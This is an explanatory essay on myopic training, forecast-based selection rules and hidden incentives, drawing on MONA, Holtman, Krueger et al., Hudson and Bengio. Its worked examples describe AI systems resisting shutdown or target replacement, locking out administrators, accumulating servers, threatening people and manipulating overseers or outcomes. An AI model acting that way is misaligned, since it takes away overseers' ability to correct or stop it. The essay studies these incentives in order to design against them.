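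A third argument, which Filan raised with Lindner, is that imagining an AI's plan in detail could manipulate the overseer. Filan used Ngo's example of an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, where the overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the best continuation contains pro-AI propaganda, and imagining it in detail influences the overseer, then the overseer rates the first paragraph higher, and a plan spread over many steps gains approval at the first step. Ngo doubts that overseers could avoid this by imagining the future less precisely, because they would then be unable to supervise a rocket project.

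Rohin Shah, senior author on *MONA*, replied to Ngo when the objection first appeared. Shah accepts that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks only about the present, and that perfect approval could be converted into a perfect reward. But people won't provide either one perfectly, and Shah thinks errors in a long-run reward are much more dangerous. Most simple rewards favour gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, so even a small error in the reward can make a catastrophic strategy optimal. A small error in approval is unlikely to do so, because an overseer would have to approve the dangerous steps.

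Suppose that every approval score is within 0.1 of what the overseer would say after careful thought. By that standard, the action with the highest score can be at most 0.2 worse than the best action available. Now suppose instead that a reward is too high by 0.1 per step in one state. With γ = 0.99, staying there permanently adds 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 to the discounted total, so a long-horizon agent might give up a lot of other reward to reach that state and prevent anyone from moving it. Small errors in approval can still accumulate over many choices, but the score for any one action includes only one of those errors.

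In reply, Ngo gave the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of actions according to how many berries they will bring, the agent learns to gain power whenever power brings more berries. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. They eventually traced their main disagreement to whether people can judge actions without estimating how good the consequences will be. Shah thinks they can, and notes that people reject some actions, such as killing one patient to provide organs for five others, without adding up the consequences.

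For a selection rule, whether the long horizon comes back depends on which number the designer uses as the score. A forecast of how many berries will follow is the approval score in Ngo's example. It contains no separate judgement about the action, so Shah's overseer has no chance to object. The forecast would also contain the error of 10 from the calculation above, which makes the approval error large. Shah's reply does support using a real person's rating of the proposed action, if that person understands the action and is willing to reject it even when the forecast looks good.

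### Approval of the action or of the future

A designer might predict the future an action leads to, then predict whether a person would approve of that future. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that someone with a powerful predictor could build artificial general intelligence this way. The builder would only have to train a model to take actions whose predicted futures a predicted human would approve of, while ignoring the problem of getting the predictor to reveal what it knows.

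Scoring an action by the forecast approval of its predicted outcome includes a human judgement, but MONA needs that judgement to be about the action itself. Suppose a system can keep a server running for a year by locking out its administrator. A manager who sees only the proposed action would probably reject it. If the manager instead sees a prediction of a year without outages, with no mention of the administrator, the forecast approval will be high. The score still takes one step to calculate, but it rewards any action that makes the year look good.

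Hubinger and colleagues also see a danger in long-run forecasts themselves. A prediction of the distant future may describe a world where a hostile superintelligence already exists. The predictor would reproduce what that system wanted people to see, and could mislead them even if its training gave it no aim to do so. In their example, a developer asks the predictor about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity. They think that if advanced AI is close, judging actions by their predicted long-term consequences would be unsafe, while forecasts of a few days to a week might be usable but risky.

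They trust predictions of ruin more than predictions of a good outcome. A prediction that the world will look wonderful after someone deploys an advanced AI could mean only that the AI has learned to control appearances. A prediction of ruin is probably reliable, and they suggest using it to persuade developers not to deploy the system.

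## Do short horizons stay short when the choice is repeated?

Acting once on a forecast of the next few days may be safe enough, but a system may act on such forecasts every morning for years. Whether its horizon stays short then depends on what carries over from one choice to the next. In the simplest case, the predictor is fixed and doesn't learn from results, so only the world changes between choices.

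### Rolling windows and fixed deadlines

In the machine example, suppose the rule chooses again each morning, and its target is always output over the next ten days. This is a rolling window, a horizon of fixed length that moves forward with every choice. As long as the machine is running, the forecasts are the same every morning, 9.56 for working at once and 8 for prevention. Repeating the choice doesn't by itself lengthen the horizon, so the rule never chooses prevention, even if the system stays in use for a decade. Without prevention, the machine has only about a 1 in 39 chance of lasting a year.

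With a 22-day window, prevention wins on any morning when it is available. A fixed deadline is different because less time remains each day. Suppose the target is total output by the end of day 100, and the parts needed for prevention could arrive on any morning.

| Morning the parts arrive | Fixed deadline, day 100 | Rolling 22-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Prevent (98 against 63.40) | Prevent |
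| Day 79, with 22 days left | Prevent (20 against 19.84) | Prevent |
| Day 80, with 21 days left | Work (19.03 against 19) | Prevent |
| Day 100, with 1 day left | Work (1 against 0) | Prevent |

Prevention loses its advantage once 21 days remain under the fixed deadline, but keeps it indefinitely under the rolling window. This weakens one of Carlsmith's hopes for myopic systems, that they would have little reason to keep power after using it. With a rolling one-hour window, fifty borrowed servers might always help in the next hour, so defending them can score well at every choice.

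### Plans that never finish

A rolling window can also make a system keep changing its plans. Today's ten-day window gives no weight to output on the eleventh day, while tomorrow's gives it full weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that an agent is sure to stick to its plans in every environment only if the relative weights of future dates stay the same as time passes. A fixed deadline meets this condition, and so does a constant discount factor γ above zero, because each day always counts γ times as much as the day before.

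In their example, an agent can collect a one-off reward or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. With a two-step window, the agent plans to wait one step and then collect. It makes the same plan at every step, so it never collects. With a discount factor of 0.9, it waits until the third step and collects 3/4.

This kind of delay is more worrying if the system gains power while it waits. Suppose a system has n servers and a one-off job worth n units when run on all of them. Each day, the system can either run the job or gain access to one more server. With a two-day window, running the job today scores n, while adding a server and running the job tomorrow scores n + 1. The rule therefore adds a server every day, without limit, and never runs the job, even though its horizon is only two days. Each addition meets the test for power-seeking,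 because waiting would gain nothing without the extra server.

Lattimore and Hutter say serious problems of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs, which often search a fixed number of moves ahead. They suggest that few games reward waiting in this way. The server example also relies on a mistaken forecast, made each day, that the system will run the job tomorrow.

### Drift

The ten-day rule chose work every morning because prevention always took two days. Suppose instead that prevention takes 2 days at first and 0.1 day less after each day of routine work, perhaps because each job leaves behind scripts and permissions that do part of the work of prevention.

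Over a ten-day window, removing the risk of stoppage is worth 10 − 9.56 = 0.44 units, so the rule switches to prevention once prevention takes less than 0.44 days. Prevention takes 0.5 days after 15 days of work and 0.4 days after 16, so the rule switches on the seventeenth morning. The machine has about an 85% chance of lasting that long.

None of the first 16 choices is power-seeking, because work would have had the best forecast each time even if prevention had stayed difficult. Someone who tested the rule on the first morning would have been right that a ten-day window was short enough then, but the longest safe window shrinks as power becomes easier to gain. The designer could repeat the test regularly, or delete leftover scripts and permissions every night so that gaining power doesn't become easier.

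### Terminal values and the Bellman equation

Designers may also lengthen the horizon themselves. A system that looks only a few steps ahead can leave things in a bad state after those steps, so designers may add a terminal value, a number that estimates how good everything afterwards will be. Chess programs do something similar when they search a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is.

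The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, explains how much a terminal value can do. Write V(s, n) for the most that a system can expect to earn from state s with n steps left. Then:

V(s, n) = the maximum over actions of [result of this step + expected V(next state, n − 1)]

V is zero when no steps are left, so we can compute V for one step left, use that to compute it for two, and continue backwards from the deadline. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same kind of recursion to define the value of a plan over an agent's fixed lifetime. Once V is known, the system only has to compare actions one step ahead. If V is accurate, it chooses the same actions as a planner that considers every step to the end.

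Suppose the machine has 1,000 days left. Working today earns 1 unit and leaves a 99% chance that the machine is still running tomorrow. The best plan from then on is two days of prevention followed by 997 days of work, so working first has an expected total of 1 + 0.99 × 997, or about 988 units. Starting prevention today earns nothing immediately but leaves 998 units to come. A rule that looks one day ahead and adds the accurate terminal value therefore chooses prevention.

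Even a crude terminal value can have this effect. Suppose the owner doesn't want the ten-day rule to wear out the machine, and so adds a bonus of v units if the machine is still running when the window closes. Working at once then scores 9.56 + 0.904v, and first preventing the owner from switching the machine off scores 8 + v. Prevention scores higher if v is more than about 16.3, so a bonus equal to 17 days' output is enough, even though the owner only asked for a machine in working order.

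A terminal value that is the same for every outcome has no such effect, because it adds the same amount to every score. Holtman's short-time-horizon agent uses a terminal value of zero. An approval score that simply forecasts later results is also a terminal value.

### Forecasting the system's own later choices

Working first scored 988 above because the calculation assumed that the system would choose prevention the next day. If the system worked unprotected for all 1,000 days, working first would score about 100. Any forecast that extends beyond the next choice needs an assumption about who will make that choice and how.

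Suppose the target is total output over 100 days, and the system chooses each day's action separately. Prevention protects the machine only if the system chooses it two days in a row, and the machine can't break down while idle.

| What the forecast assumes from tomorrow | Work today | Start prevention today | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stays in use and chooses well | 97.03 | 98 | Start prevention |
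| A default policy takes over and always works | 63.40 | 63.03 | Work |
| The system shuts down and the machine stands idle | 1 | 0 | Work |

The default policy removes the incentive because the forecast no longer assumes the system's own help tomorrow. This only protects against plans that need later steps. If a single command could complete both days of prevention, it would score 98 against 63.40 under the same default policy. A forecast that assumes the system shuts down after acting is stricter, but it can still favor actions whose effects last without further help. For example, changing the administrator's password raises the chance that the server is running at 3 p.m. even if the system shuts down immediately afterwards.

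The designer has to state what the forecast assumes about the system's later choices, or the predictor will supply a default. Starting prevention today is good evidence that the system will finish it tomorrow, so a predictor with data on the system's usual behavior will probably assume that prevention continues. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways for an agent to treat its own choices as evidence. It can update only on its next action, or on its whole future policy. Similarly, a selection rule can use a forecast of what follows if the system starts prevention today, or of what follows if it carries out a stated plan for 100 days. The two approaches agree when no later choices remain.

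Accurate forecasts of later choices can prevent some problems. Suppose the system in the server example will close on a known date. On the last day, it will run the job. On the day before, it will add a server, because it forecasts that it will run the job the next day. On the day before that, it will run the job, because adding a server would only lead to adding another, and it would earn nothing within the two-day window. Repeating this reasoning back to the start shows that the system runs the job on the first or second day, so it adds at most one server rather than one every day.

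But accurate forecasts can also give a system a reason to control its later choices. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that knows it will soon become short-sighted may benefit from giving something up to commit itself to a plan in advance. Suppose a rule has a 22-day window, and the owner intends to replace its target next week with one that leads to less output. Blocking the replacement then improves the forecast, so people may not be able to keep a system safe by revising its target between choices. If the window closes before the next choice, this incentive disappears, and the three assumptions in the table all give the same forecast.

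Holtman instead has the designer build a deliberately false assumption into the agent's planning. The agent has an emergency stop button, but in the simulated world it uses for planning, pressing the button has no effect on what it can do next. Blocking the button therefore gains nothing directly. In the machine example, suppose a worn bearing accounts for half of the 1% daily risk and the owner's switch for the other half. Forecasts that ignore the switch would still favour two days of maintenance on the bearing once the horizon reached 30 days, but they would show no benefit from disabling the switch.

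An agent can still have an indirect incentive to block people's access to the button. In Holtman's example, an agent rewarded for making paperclips considers threatening people to make them help. The people in its simulated world react like real people, so the threat works better if the agent first blocks their access to the button. Holtman adds a timer that stops the agent after a set number of steps, and a second safeguard that stops it if its best plan has a suspiciously high expected reward. The second safeguard would be easy to add to a selection rule, because the rule already computes that expected reward.

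### Tests of hidden incentives

All of this assumes that the predictor stays the same. But developers usually retrain predictors on new data, which the predictors may have influenced, and discard versions that do badly. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change the data they later receive. For example, a system that predicts what users will click on could become more accurate by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and they warn that a change in the training method can make the learner start acting on it.

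They built two very simple tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step, so it is easy to predict. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the later error smaller. A learner fails the test if it makes the false prediction to reduce its later error.

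In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, though, so an agent with γ = 0 should defect. Cooperation is harmless here, but it shows that the agent is giving up reward now for reward later, which the designers meant to rule out.

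Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed. Their objective still had a γ of zero and the performance measure was the same, so the far-sighted behaviour came from the procedure that decided which learners to keep.

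Shorter intervals between replacements made failure more common, which is surprising if the only cause is that selection has a longer horizon than the learners. Agents sometimes cooperated even with selection after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with a population of five cooperators. If one switches to defecting, it scores best on that step, and the procedure copies it. On the next step, its earlier defection gives it the worst score, so the procedure overwrites it. Cooperators tend to have cooperated on the previous step too, so selection on current reward favours them.

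To separate the two causes, they tried an outer training procedure that maximized total reward over each interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with γ = 0 and no selection among learners. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent usually repeats its last choice, so it mostly samples cooperation after cooperating and defection after defecting, which can make the two actions look about equally good.

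Those Q-learning runs used a special starting point, including an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. The learners were tiny, and the prisoner's dilemma agents trained with population-based training had only one adjustable number. The tests are good evidence that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but they provide little evidence about how often large models would fail. Results from an already trained language model would be harder to interpret, because a model that cooperated might only be imitating cooperative people in its training data.

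### Giving the benefit to someone else

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the next learner to arrive collects the benefit, so selection favours the newcomer over the one that cooperated. Swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour to near the ordinary level in both tests, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every Q-learning run, it prevented cooperation from becoming the usual choice.

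In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy but also changed the users faster. Swapping learners between copies of the environment made no clear difference to how much the users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuited to this task because the copies diverged, so a good recommendation in one could be bad in another. A forecasting system that serves a single country or company has no interchangeable copies of its environment.

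Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, identifies four ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes even if nobody trains it to:

1. The model searches for the prediction with the best expected score, either by design or because it has learned to.
2. Something other than ordinary training selects among models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
3. A model trained only on historical data carries its habits into a setting where its predictions affect the result.
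4. Developers build powerful models by a method that doesn't rely on gradual error correction.

In a hospital example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Under ordinary training, the forecast for these patients would keep swinging back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that chose its forecast to get the best expected score would settle on exactly 70%, because that is the closest it can get to the 90% death rate without triggering the extra care.

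Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others. In the earlier Brier score example, a forecaster gained about 0.06 by steering the rule to a more predictable action. Under Hudson's scoring, a rival that also forecasts that action honestly gains the same amount, so the difference between their scores stays at zero. Hudson proves that if every predictor knows the true probabilities, none has an incentive to influence the choice, and the decision-maker can safely take the action with the best forecast. In small experiments, this scoring also removed manipulative behavior that models had already learned.

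Both remedies give a rival the benefit when a predictor makes the world more predictable. They address the predictor's stake in its own accuracy but do not change the target of the selection rule.

### Training that ignores the effects of forecasts

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid giving the predictor such a stake by requiring consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a predictor because of what its forecasts cause. The requirement applies to choosing which version to keep as well as to the training objective, so it would rule out population-based training on results after deployment. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, attributes sycophancy in current assistants to training that makes them "care" about the effects of their outputs.

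A predictor trained this way can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If someone asks what will happen after a particular forecast is released, training rewards the predictor for answering correctly, whether the outcome is good or bad.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically, as a symmetry. If two futures follow equally well from the same past, swapping them shouldn't change how training treats a predictor. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right can't steer the number towards +5, because it would have to push right from both −3 and +3. If it pushes right from −3, symmetry requires it to push left from +3. It could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.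 Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is strong and hard to verify from a predictor's answers alone.

Developers reintroduce repetition when they train the next version. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, but the results of earlier forecasts can enter the dataset for a later run. Training then rewards the new predictor for describing a world that its predecessor helped to shape, but not for having shaped it. The way people choose between versions poses a greater risk. A company that used five predictors for a few months and kept the one whose forecasts had most often come true would be running a slow form of population-based training.

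Consequence-invariant training also doesn't limit how a selection rule uses honest forecasts. An accurate predictor with no incentive to influence the outcome will still forecast 998 for prevention and 988 for working first, so a rule with a 1,000-day target will choose prevention. Bengio and colleagues' safety guarantee doesn't cover agents built around their Predictor, though they require the scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit.

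Repetition can also weaken Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, which withholds a forecast if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount or more. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The guardrail checks each release separately, so, as they acknowledge, many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect. If each of 1,000 releases raised the log-odds by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million chance of harm would become about 2%. For a system that runs for a limited time, they suggest dividing a total risk budget among its releases. They leave other approaches, such as resetting the budget after each episode or adjusting the limit as the system runs, to future work.
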